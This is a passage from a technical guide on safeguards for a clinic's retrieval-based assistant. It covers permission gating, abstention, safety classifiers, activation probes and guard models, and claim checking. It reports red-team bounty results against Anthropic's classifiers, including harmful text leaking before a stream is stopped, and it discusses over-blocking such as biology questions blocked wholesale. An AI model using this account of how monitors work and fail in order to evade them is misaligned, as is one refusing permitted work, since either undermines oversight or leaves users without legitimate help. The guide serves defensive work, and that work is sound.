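The obvious remedies did not solve the problem either. Instructing the filters to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate on requests for three of the five filters, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Making one model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about half a percentage point. The easier solution is to give the filter the request without the documents.

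Strictly, this argument concerns what the screen reads, not when it runs. To save time, an operator could start the search and the screen together and discard the documents if the screen blocks the request. Some searches would be wasted, but the screen's decision would be just as independent. The operator only has to keep the documents from the model until the screen has decided.

### Danger that appears only with the documents

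A harmless request can retrieve information that the assistant should not reveal. If a patient asks for a summary of their discharge letter and someone has filed a page about another patient in the same record, the summary may include details from that page. Screening the request alone cannot detect this.

An and colleagues also found that, when asked harmful questions, Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time with safe documents and 31.5% of the time when at least one document was unsafe. A harmful question that gets past the screen is therefore much more dangerous when the collection contains the answer. Passing the screen should allow a request to go to the retrieval gate, but the decision to release the answer should be made separately.

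The operator could have a second classifier judge the documents on their own, which avoids the distortion that She and colleagues measured. A harmless question and a harmless document can still produce a harmful answer, as when the model uses ordinary facts for a harmful purpose, and only a filter that checks the draft answer can catch this.

### Permission to read a document

The retrieval gate's most basic rule is to search only what the person asking may see. The clinic's collection holds leaflets that anyone may read and records that each belong to one patient. Software cuts every document into short passages and labels each one with who may see it. When a patient asks about his back pain, the gate takes his identity from his login, never from what he types, and lets the search rank only the passages whose labels give him access.

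If the clinic searches everything and deletes the forbidden passages afterwards, the model receives nothing when the top five results all belong to other patients, even though a permitted passage in sixth place might have answered the question. Giving the model all five results and instructing it to keep other people's records secret is worse, because the instruction makes a leak less likely but doesn't prevent it.

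Labels have to match the text that the model receives. Egan and colleagues describe a common setup where the search compares short passages but the program passes the model the whole document, or a major section of it. The passages inherit their labels from the longer text, which works if one rule covers the whole document. But a ward's handover sheet might mention six patients, and permission to read one patient's line should not put the other five patients' details into the prompt. Labels must also change when permissions do, such as when a staff member leaves.

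Researchers have paid less attention to access control for stored passages than its importance suggests. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and scored each protective measure from 0 to 1. Access control got 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. These scores reflect how the papers treat a measure, not how well it performs, and ordinary databases have enforced permissions for decades. Still, Bodea and colleagues found few proposals that consider what a particular user is entitled to know. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, found that 31 of 43 papers on RAG security were about attacks and only 9 about defences.

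Much of the work on privacy is instead about *masking*, which replaces names and other personal details with placeholders before anyone can search the text. Mușetoiu masked details in 81% of the agency's support tickets. The model's drafts improved because it wrote templates with blanks instead of copying an earlier person's details.

Masking was hard to get right, however. A later test question revealed a technician's full name that the first two rounds had missed. The software had also mistaken two common Romanian words for usernames and masked them throughout the collection for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages. Masking cannot replace permissions at a clinic, because an answer about a patient's own prescription needs the details masking would remove.

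Stored answers need the same protection as documents. Bodea and colleagues warn that saved replies and conversation histories can expose private information to a later user. If the clinic stores approved answers to save time, it should keep those based on a patient's record out of the shared store.

### Access to databases

Some assistants query a database as well as searching documents. For these, the relevant rule is *least privilege*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which gives a program only the access it needs for its task. Mușetoiu applied it in three ways. The assistant connects through an account that can read data but not change it. A separate check rejects any command other than a read request. The assistant can draft a correction to the database, but a technician has to review and run it.

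These precautions overlap deliberately, so if the check let a bad command through, the account would still lack permission to carry it out. They are much stronger than an instruction to the model because they apply regardless of what the model writes.

Read-only permissions protect the data from damage, but they do not make it private. An account that can read every patient's record satisfies a read-only rule but gives the assistant far more than it needs to answer one patient. The clinic's account should also use the identity from the login to restrict which records the assistant can read.

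### Sources with an interest in the answer

A document that the user is allowed to read can still be a poor basis for an answer. If an assistant searches the web for information on painkillers, it may find accurate figures on the website of a manufacturer with a strong commercial interest in which one the reader chooses. The model can repeat the figures without saying who supplied them, and a check on whether the source supports each claim would not catch the omission.

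Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose four ways to treat such pages. The gate can *pass* a page to the model, *contextualise* it by attaching a note on the source's interests, *exclude* it, or send it for *review* if those interests are unclear. The choice depends on both the page and the question, so the manufacturer's page might need a warning when someone asks which painkiller is best but not when someone asks who makes a particular one.

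The decision rests on four ratings, each between 0 and 1:

Score = (*I* × *A* × *O* × *P*)^(1/4)

*I* is the source's stake in the question, *A* is how strongly the page argues for one side, *O* is how well it hides that stake, and *P* is how independent it appears. A page with ratings of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 scores about 0.55, just over the main threshold of 0.50.

Because the formula multiplies the ratings, a single zero makes the score zero. A manufacturer's page that openly declares its interest has an *O* of 0, so it passes however large its stake. But the model may receive an excerpt without the declaration, or leave the declaration out of the draft, which is the failure the method is meant to prevent. Zhou and Qian do warn that a low score does not prove that a page is independent. An operator might do better to contextualise every page with a large stake, whatever its score.

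The method exists only as a prototype. Two reviewers rated 200 web pages, ten for each of 20 questions, but never rated the same page, so their agreement can't be measured. Zhou and Qian then simulated a gate using the reviewers' own scores, which shows what a classifier could achieve if it matched those scores perfectly. At a threshold of 0.50, the gate kept 61.7% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages counting for more, and left at least three pages for 19 of the 20 questions. At a stricter threshold of 0.40, it kept 45.9% and left at least three pages for 17 questions.

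The simulated gate only passed pages, excluded them or sent them for review. Zhou and Qian did not test the fourth action, contextualising, which may be the most useful because it keeps the evidence. They also generated no answers, so it is still unknown whether gating improves what users read. Gating also matters little for an assistant that searches only leaflets its own clinic has chosen.

### Declining to answer on weak evidence

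When the permitted documents do not contain a good answer, the search still returns the closest matches, and the model may write a confident draft from them. To prevent this, the gate can score each document and *abstain* (request no draft) if every score falls below a threshold.

A score that predicts a correct answer is hard to find. Search software usually scores documents by how closely they resemble the question, which can be misleading when the question contains a mistake. Suppose a patient asks, "Since ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, how many can I take?" A general leaflet on ibuprofen doses closely resembles the question but would not correct his mistake.

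Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trained a scoring model for such cases. For each training question, another model wrote several versions with a false assumption or a distraction added. The researchers then gave a language model one document at a time and counted how often it still answered correctly:

Document's score = versions answered correctly ÷ versions tried

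A document that led to the right answer for four versions out of five scored 0.8. The scoring model learned to predict this score, so the gate does not have to repeat the experiment for every question. The gate passes along only documents that score above the threshold, and abstains if none do.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 3,610 questions that they had altered in the same way. When the system answered every question, it was right 52.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.0% when the system declined the 20% of questions with the weakest evidence, and to 78.0% when it declined half. The table shows these results per 1,000 questions.

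| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 526 | 474 | 0 |
| 800 | 496 | 304 | 200 |
| 500 | 390 | 110 | 500 |

Declining the first 200 questions avoids 170 wrong answers and loses 30 right ones, assuming that the other answers stay the same. Declining the next 300 avoids 194 wrong answers but loses 106 right ones. Each further round of declining loses more right answers for every wrong one it avoids, and the operator has to decide when to stop. Even among the few questions with the highest scores, some answers were wrong.

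A standard relevance score was a much worse basis for abstaining, since declining the questions it rated lowest barely improved accuracy. Systems that rely on similarity alone may have the same problem. Mușetoiu's assistant uses a question's similarity to past tickets to decide whether to answer it simply, use a larger model or hand it to a person. This requires nothing extra, but the operator should check that questions with high similarity scores actually get good answers.

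A benchmark result supports this kind of abstention, but there has been no trial with users. A language model wrote the misleading questions, and a small model answered them. Patients' mistakes may be less obvious in real use, and the best threshold for a clinic could be quite different.

The gate itself can also weaken the evidence. In one incident at the Romanian agency, the collection held an almost identical ticket from a few weeks earlier, and the search ranked it first or second. A rule that favoured official manuals then moved eight manual passages above it, and the answer never mentioned the ticket. Mușetoiu fixed this by reserving places at the front of the prompt for the closest matches.

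The clinic should therefore log whether the search found nothing useful or the gate withheld something. The patient should see the same message in both cases, because "you may not see that document" would confirm that the document exists. For a question about warfarin, the assistant could send the question to a pharmacist and tell the patient that the pharmacist will reply.

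## Safety filters on the drafted answer

Once the model has written a draft, the safety filter checks whether showing it to the user could cause harm, which is a separate question from whether the draft is true. A wrong opening time is harmless, for example, but instructions for making a poison are more dangerous the more accurate they are. The best-documented filters come from Anthropic, which built them to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A clinic could build a filter in the same way for the different risks it faces.

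### From written policy to threshold

The first step is a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy a constitution and uses it to list, in ordinary language, the kinds of content to block and allow. Its chemical-weapons policy blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows school chemistry and lists of common medicines. The allowed list needs as much care as the blocked one, because refining it reduced false blocks. A clinic might block advice to stop a prescribed drug and allow general information about side effects.

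The developer next turns the policy into training examples. Few organisations have thousands of labelled dangerous answers, so Sharma and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write questions in every category of the policy, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed accidental refusals, because labelling them "harmful" would have mistrained the classifier. Software then translated and paraphrased the examples to vary their wording, and the researchers added ordinary harmless text. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without collecting anything by hand.

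The classifier is a language model that the developer trains further on these examples. Larger classifiers and more training examples both improved results.

The last step is to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false blocks they would accept, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit was false blocks on 5% of single messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An operator can also use different thresholds for different kinds of text. The service described in Microsoft's *Content filtering* lets customers set the severity level for each category of harm, separately for the user's message and the model's answer. A clinic could then accept a patient's description of a violent assault but block a violent reply.

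### The 2025 system and its costs

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The answer classifier produced a new score after every token, and the system stopped the answer as soon as a score passed the threshold.

A prototype that put safety far ahead of convenience refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its test questions about weapons. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. None of them reported a method that drew out answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic will stop many attacks even if it is poor at telling good requests from bad. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional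 Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bounty programme on the first-generation system had turned up one method that worked across questions.

The improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It cut the success rate of automated attacks seeking chemical-weapons information from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the assistant by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tried three ways of prompting a larger model to act as the filter, and all three refused ordinary traffic more often and used more computation.

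The 0.38-point figure applies to a policy that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's wider weapons policy, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Readers therefore need to know which policy was used to interpret a figure for false blocks.

### Reading the answer with the question

A classifier that receives only the answer lacks information it may need. "Yes, two should be fine" is harmless if the question was about library books and dangerous if it was about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. This used 50% more compute than the 2025 design because a larger classifier now processed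 every answer.

The user's question gives a filter useful context, but retrieved documents can interfere with the filter, as the previous section showed. On Anthropic's current Fable models, the checks cover everything the model receives, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users that text they never typed can therefore trigger a block.

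To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues used a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and a more expensive one checks only what the first one flags. A flag from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set its threshold low and accept many false alarms. Their first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

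Cost per exchange = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

That is less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. With a more efficient second classifier and other engineering improvements, the cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the original exchange classifier.

In a cascade, the second classifier never receives a harmful draft that the first one misses, so the system's recall can't be higher than the first classifier's. If the first catches 98% of harmful drafts and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this limit by setting the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

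### Probes on the model's internal activations

The first classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a check that reuses work the main model has already done. As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, at each of its layers. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

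*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *W*ᵀψₜ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number *z* into a number between 0 and 1.

Running a probe takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a Google model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small model with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

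A probe that scores every token can overreact to one of them, such as the word "overdose" in a sentence about avoiding one. The researchers therefore average the raw scores, *z*, over the latest *M* tokens before applying σ:

Smoothed score at token *t* = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) ÷ *M*

They averaged the probe's scores over a window of 16 tokens. Suppose that one token scores 6 and the 15 before it each score −2. Without smoothing, the probe would report a 99.8% probability of harm. With smoothing, the average score is −1.5, which gives 18%. If eight of the 16 tokens score 6, the average is 2 and the probability rises to 88%, so sustained evidence still triggers the probe. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In live use, the system keeps a single running average instead of storing the last 16 scores.

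Training the probe raises another difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same polite sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that sentence towards 50%, although the sentence itself is innocent. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token by how strongly the probe already indicates harm there:

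Weight at token *t* = *e*^(smoothed score at *t*) ÷ sum of *e*^(smoothed score) over all tokens

The shared opening gets a low score, so it hardly affects training. A confident false alarm gets a high weight, which is appropriate because a single one is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the cascade's second classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two external classifiers. The probe's verdicts were less correlated with the external classifier's than those of the two external classifiers were with each other, and a second check helps most when this correlation is low. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to measure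 it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

A clinic that rents its model depends on the supplier to run the probe, and changing the model means training a new probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google tried to use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and training them on long texts instead cost more than ten times as much.

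### How the 2026 system performed

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an external classifier. The verdict then depends on both scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

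To measure misses, Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to find one method that would get answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist made from an unprotected model's answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The table compares that system with the earlier designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

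| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

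Anthropic's figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The reduction from the 2025 design is about 29-fold. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but only about a third lower than the rebuilt 2025 design's rate. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

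The evidence on misses is limited despite the large number of attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Pooling the results from the three systems that check the request and answer together gives firmer evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate. This comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the protected model between rounds. Determined experts have still got past filters of this kind.

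### Rules, guard models and prompted large models

Most operators will choose a ready-made filter rather than build one. The simplest is a rule that blocks text containing particular words or patterns. It runs almost instantly and always gives the same result for the same text, and staff can read the rule to see why it blocked something. But a rule that blocks the word "overdose" will also block a leaflet on how to avoid one.

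A *guard model* is a language model, usually a small one, trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are well-known examples that anyone can download. An operator can also give a large general-purpose model a written policy and ask it to judge whether text complies. This takes no training, so the operator can change the policy by editing its text.

Researchers usually compare these filters by F1, the measure that combines precision and recall:

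F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with 50% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 62%, and so does one with 80% precision and 50% recall. Half of the drafts the first filter blocks are harmless, while the second misses half of the harmful drafts. An operator therefore needs to know a filter's precision and recall as well as its F1.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models with two large models that were given instructions but no examples. The table shows their results, averaged over five test sets. The last two columns come from a test in which each filter checked an answer repeatedly as its sentences arrived.

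| Filter | Type | F1 on whole answers | Harmful answers flagged within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Guard model | 88.7% | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | Guard model | 88.3% | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 80.6% | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted large model | 86.1% | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prompted large model | 78.7% | 53.6% | 9.0% |

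SentGuard's lead deserves some caution because the researchers created both the model and one of the five test sets. A more informative result is that WildGuard, an older guard model with only 7 billion weights, matched or beat both large models on whole answers. Newer or more carefully prompted large models might do better. However, WildGuard flagged three times as many harmless answers as SentGuard, despite having almost the same F1.

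*Exstill* (November 2026) reports a similar gap for its developers' own 4-billion-weight guard model. In the paper's tests, the model came within about one point of the best Qwen3Guard model on F1 but flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless items, less than half the Qwen3Guard model's rate. It also had a higher F1 than OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a 21-billion-weight model that takes the operator's policy in its prompt.

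Using more computation doesn't reliably make a filter better. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) is at least ten times smaller than most of its rivals, but it came within two points of the best F1 score and ran up to 16.6 times faster. In the same tests, the largest guard model, with 27 billion weights, did worse than several smaller ones. Having a filter write out its reasoning before giving a verdict may not help either. In *RealGuard* (2026), a filter that did so took 792 milliseconds per item, while one that kept its reasoning internal took 57 milliseconds and had a slightly higher F1 score on requests.

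Guard models can also share the faults of word lists. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that, in tests by the developers of another filter, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and IBM's Granite raised more false alarms as harmless texts contained more suspicious-looking words. Before choosing a guard model, a clinic should test it on its own leaflets about overdoses, suicide and drug interactions.

A combination of filters makes sense for many operators. Rules can handle named drugs and other fixed terms, a guard model can check every draft, and a prompted large model can give a second opinion on drafts the guard model flags.

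### Holding the draft or checking it as it streams

The operator also has to decide when the filter runs. The operator can hold the whole draft until the check is finished, or *stream* the answer, showing each part soon after the model writes it. Holding the draft lets the filter check the complete text before the user sees any of it, but it makes the user wait.

Yu and colleagues calculated the delay for a 160-token answer and a filter that takes 36 milliseconds per check. If the model writes 40 tokens a second and the operator holds the draft until it has been checked, the user waits about four seconds for the first word. The check accounts for less than 1% of that wait.

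One proposed compromise is to release the answer in chunks of about ten tokens, roughly a short sentence each. While the filter checks one chunk, the model writes the next. The first words appear after about 0.3 seconds. Because of this overlap, the checks add only 36 milliseconds to the total time at ordinary speeds. If the model had to stop for each of the 16 checks, they would add 576 milliseconds.

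But partial answers are harder to judge. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that other researchers had applied filters trained on whole answers to unfinished ones, which makes the filters less accurate. Yu and colleagues measured the effect by training two versions of their filter. On one test set, the version trained only on whole answers caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences, while the version trained on both whole and partial answers caught 89%.

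Repeated checks also give a harmless answer more chances to trigger a false alarm. The problem was worst on a test set whose answers included the model's reasoning. There, three guard models designed for whole answers flagged between 45% and 59% of the harmless answers at some point.

A filter can also estimate how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter trained to do this. Researchers had a model continue each partial answer in several ways, measured how harmful the continuations were, and trained the filter to predict that result from the partial answer alone. Its F1 on streamed answers was 81.9%, slightly above the 80.4% of a Qwen3Guard model built for streaming.

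A streaming filter can't take back what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues measured this problem on 10,000 answers to attempted attacks, of which their system blocked 9,670. They cut each answer at the point where the answer classifier would have stopped it, and a language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers already contained harmful information. That is 1.17% of all attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system did not block.

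The software around the filter has to work too. During tests of the 2025 prototype, a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier stops an answer, the stream ends with a "refusal" signal after part of the text has already gone out. An operator who rents the model then has to decide whether their software should remove that text from the screen and what it should show instead.

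Stopping a medical answer partway can make it dangerous. If the model is writing, "You can take two tablets every four hours unless you also take warfarin," and the filter stops it after "four hours", the patient sees the dose without the warning. Releasing only complete sentences prevents this unless the warning comes in the next sentence. For questions about a patient's own prescription, the clinic should hold the whole draft. A pharmacist has to read it anyway, so streaming would save no time.

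### Filters for particular fields

General filters can miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender gives to an asset offered as security. Someone who asks how to hide haircuts is asking for help with deception, but a filter that misses the word's financial meaning could classify the request as harmless.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for finance, medicine and law. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write harmful and harmless questions about them. Three other models then labelled the questions and answers, and the researchers kept those that at least two models labelled the same way. The table gives the F1 scores of several filters on answers in each field.

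| Filter | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 82.4% | 62.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| ExpGuard | 96.7% | 86.2% | 92.4% |

The tested version of the moderation service was nearly useless in medicine, so a clinic can't assume that a filter for abusive content will catch dangerous medical advice. WildGuard scored about 20 points lower in medicine than in the other two fields.

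ExpGuard's advantage is less certain. Its training and test questions came from the same process, which favors it over the other filters. People with banking experience checked the finance labels, but no doctors or lawyers checked the others. When Choi and colleagues retrained the model without the specialist examples, its F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% on specialist questions but only from 92.7% to 92.0% on specialist answers. The specialist examples therefore added very little for checking drafts, and most of the lead over other filters must have another cause.

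Some medical harm involves no suspicious request or vocabulary. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) used chatbot answers that experts had labelled for medical, ethical and legal risk under Japanese rules. In one case, a patient with chronic lung disease who could no longer climb the stairs at train stations asked about treatment. The chatbot's recommendations included regular exercise. An expert marked the answer as a medical risk because such patients should not force themselves through movements that leave them breathless.

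Their filter works in three rounds. One language model first judges the answer on all three risks. Models prompted to act as a medical specialist, an ethicist and a lawyer then review that judgment using retrieved documents, and a final model settles any disagreements. On 126 test answers, the average F1 was 80%, counting the risky and acceptable categories equally. The filter got all three labels right for only 76 answers (60.3%). A filter that got each label right about 84% of the time would produce that result if errors on the three labels were unrelated. A version that kept the rounds of review but left out the specialist roles got all three labels right slightly more often, for 62.7% of answers.

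A filter with these results could help decide which answers a pharmacist reads first, but it should not release medical advice on its own. Its medical label is also broader than a safety filter's would normally be, because the experts applied it to any answer containing inaccurate medical information, which the claim filter is mainly meant to catch.

### Where false blocks fall

An average rate of false blocks across all traffic can hide a high rate in one field. The 2025 classifiers blocked harmless chemistry questions more often than other harmless questions. A system that refuses 0.05% of general traffic could refuse a far larger share at a toxicology clinic, where ordinary questions resemble the ones the policy forbids.

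Anthropic knowingly accepted such a concentration in 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the policy to spell out more harmless uses that it allows, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, these changes reduced biology blocks by about 85%, and the company said users should see far fewer blocks on everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification rather than a looser policy.

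The harm from a mistaken block also depends on what happens next. When a classifier blocks a biology question on a Fable model, the system normally passes it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. The user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. A clinic could similarly replace a blocked draft with the relevant leaflet or send the question to a pharmacist.

Telling users about a block matters because they can't report one they don't know about. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had apologised for its handling of Fable 5's safeguards on AI development work and would make them visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

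Published flag rates are a poor guide to what a particular operator will see. Test sets often include harmless items chosen because they look dangerous, so a filter that flags 7% of them may flag much less of a clinic's daily traffic, or more if patients mostly ask about drugs and symptoms. The clinic can find out with a shadow deployment like Anthropic's, running the filter on its own drafts for a month without acting on the results. A pharmacist would then read everything the filter flagged and a random sample of what it passed.

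## Checking the draft's factual claims

A draft can pass the safety filter and still be wrong, so the claim filter separately checks whether the evidence supports what the draft asserts.

### How often models guess

Better models have not removed the need for this check. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmarking firm's test of factual recall in fields such as health and law, measures what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly:

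Guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%.

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model has much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate.

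Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed models' guessing on the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give marks for right answers and take none away for wrong ones, so a model that attempts every question scores better than one that declines questions it can't answer.

The firm's test measures recall, but a clinic's assistant has leaflets to work from. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) measured how much such documents help by putting 62 questions about cancer to chatbots built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Experienced clinicians checked the answers for invented names and medically harmful errors. Without documents, the chatbots answered every question, and about 40% of the answers contained such errors.

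GPT-4 did much better with reviewed pages from Japan's National Cancer Center than with Google results. Using the reviewed pages, it answered 22 of the 31 questions they covered, with no errors, and declined all 31 questions they did not cover. With Google results, it answered 16 of those uncovered questions and made errors in 6 of them. These models are now old, but the study suggests that a claim filter has the most errors to catch when the collection is poor or lacks the answer.

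### From a draft to a verdict on each claim

Suppose the model drafts a slightly different answer to the warfarin question: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer, and it doesn't affect warfarin. One or two ibuprofen tablets will do no harm."

The filter first splits the draft into single claims, usually with a language model. The draft's second sentence makes two claims, one of which could be right and the other wrong. Each claim must make sense alone, so the splitter also has to replace "it" with "paracetamol". It must keep conditions attached to the claims they limit. "Two tablets are fine if you don't take warfarin" has to stay whole, because "two tablets are fine" is a different and dangerous claim.

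The filter then searches for evidence on each claim in the documents that the retrieval gate allowed. A separate search for each claim can find a passage that the search for the whole question ranked too low. The filter then checks whether the evidence supports the claim and recommends what to do. The leaflet wording in this table is invented.

| Claim | Closest passage in the leaflets | Verdict | Action |
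|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin | "Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely if you take warfarin." | Supported | Keep |
| Paracetamol is usually safer for people who take warfarin | "Paracetamol is usually the better choice." | Supported | Keep |
| Paracetamol doesn't affect warfarin | "An occasional dose is unlikely to affect warfarin, but regular use can." | Partly supported | Soften to match the leaflet |
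| One or two ibuprofen tablets will do no harm | "Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor advises it." | Not supported | Remove |

A softened sentence is a new claim, so the filter should check it again. Removing a sentence can leave a reassurance without the warning that qualified it, as can stopping a streamed answer partway.

Sometimes the unsupported claim is the whole answer. If the patient had asked only how many ibuprofen tablets he could take, deleting the fourth claim would leave his question unanswered. The filter would then recommend returning the draft to the model with the verdicts, or passing it to the pharmacist.

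An operator can check whether a source supports a claim by prompting a large language model or by using an *entailment model*, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on biographies that language models had written from Wikipedia pages. An entailment model with 184 million weights matched or beat language models many times its size. The paper reports that it needed over 100 times less computation, though the paper's own table of estimates shows a difference of about 30 times for a single pass, compared with the large model that needs the least computation.

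Larger language models were not reliably better judges. Judges did better when asked for a number instead of a yes or no, and averaging several verdicts also helped, but having the judge write out its reasoning did not consistently help. Chen and colleagues gave every system a reference text that contained the answer, so an operator whose search sometimes misses the answer should expect worse results.

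A claim filter checks whether a source supports a claim, so even a perfect one can pass a false claim if the source is wrong. When Nishisako and colleagues asked which mushroom works best against cancer, the chatbots with Google results named turkey tail, an answer the clinicians rejected for lack of evidence. A claim filter would have passed that answer if one of the web pages made the same claim.

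### What a citation has to do

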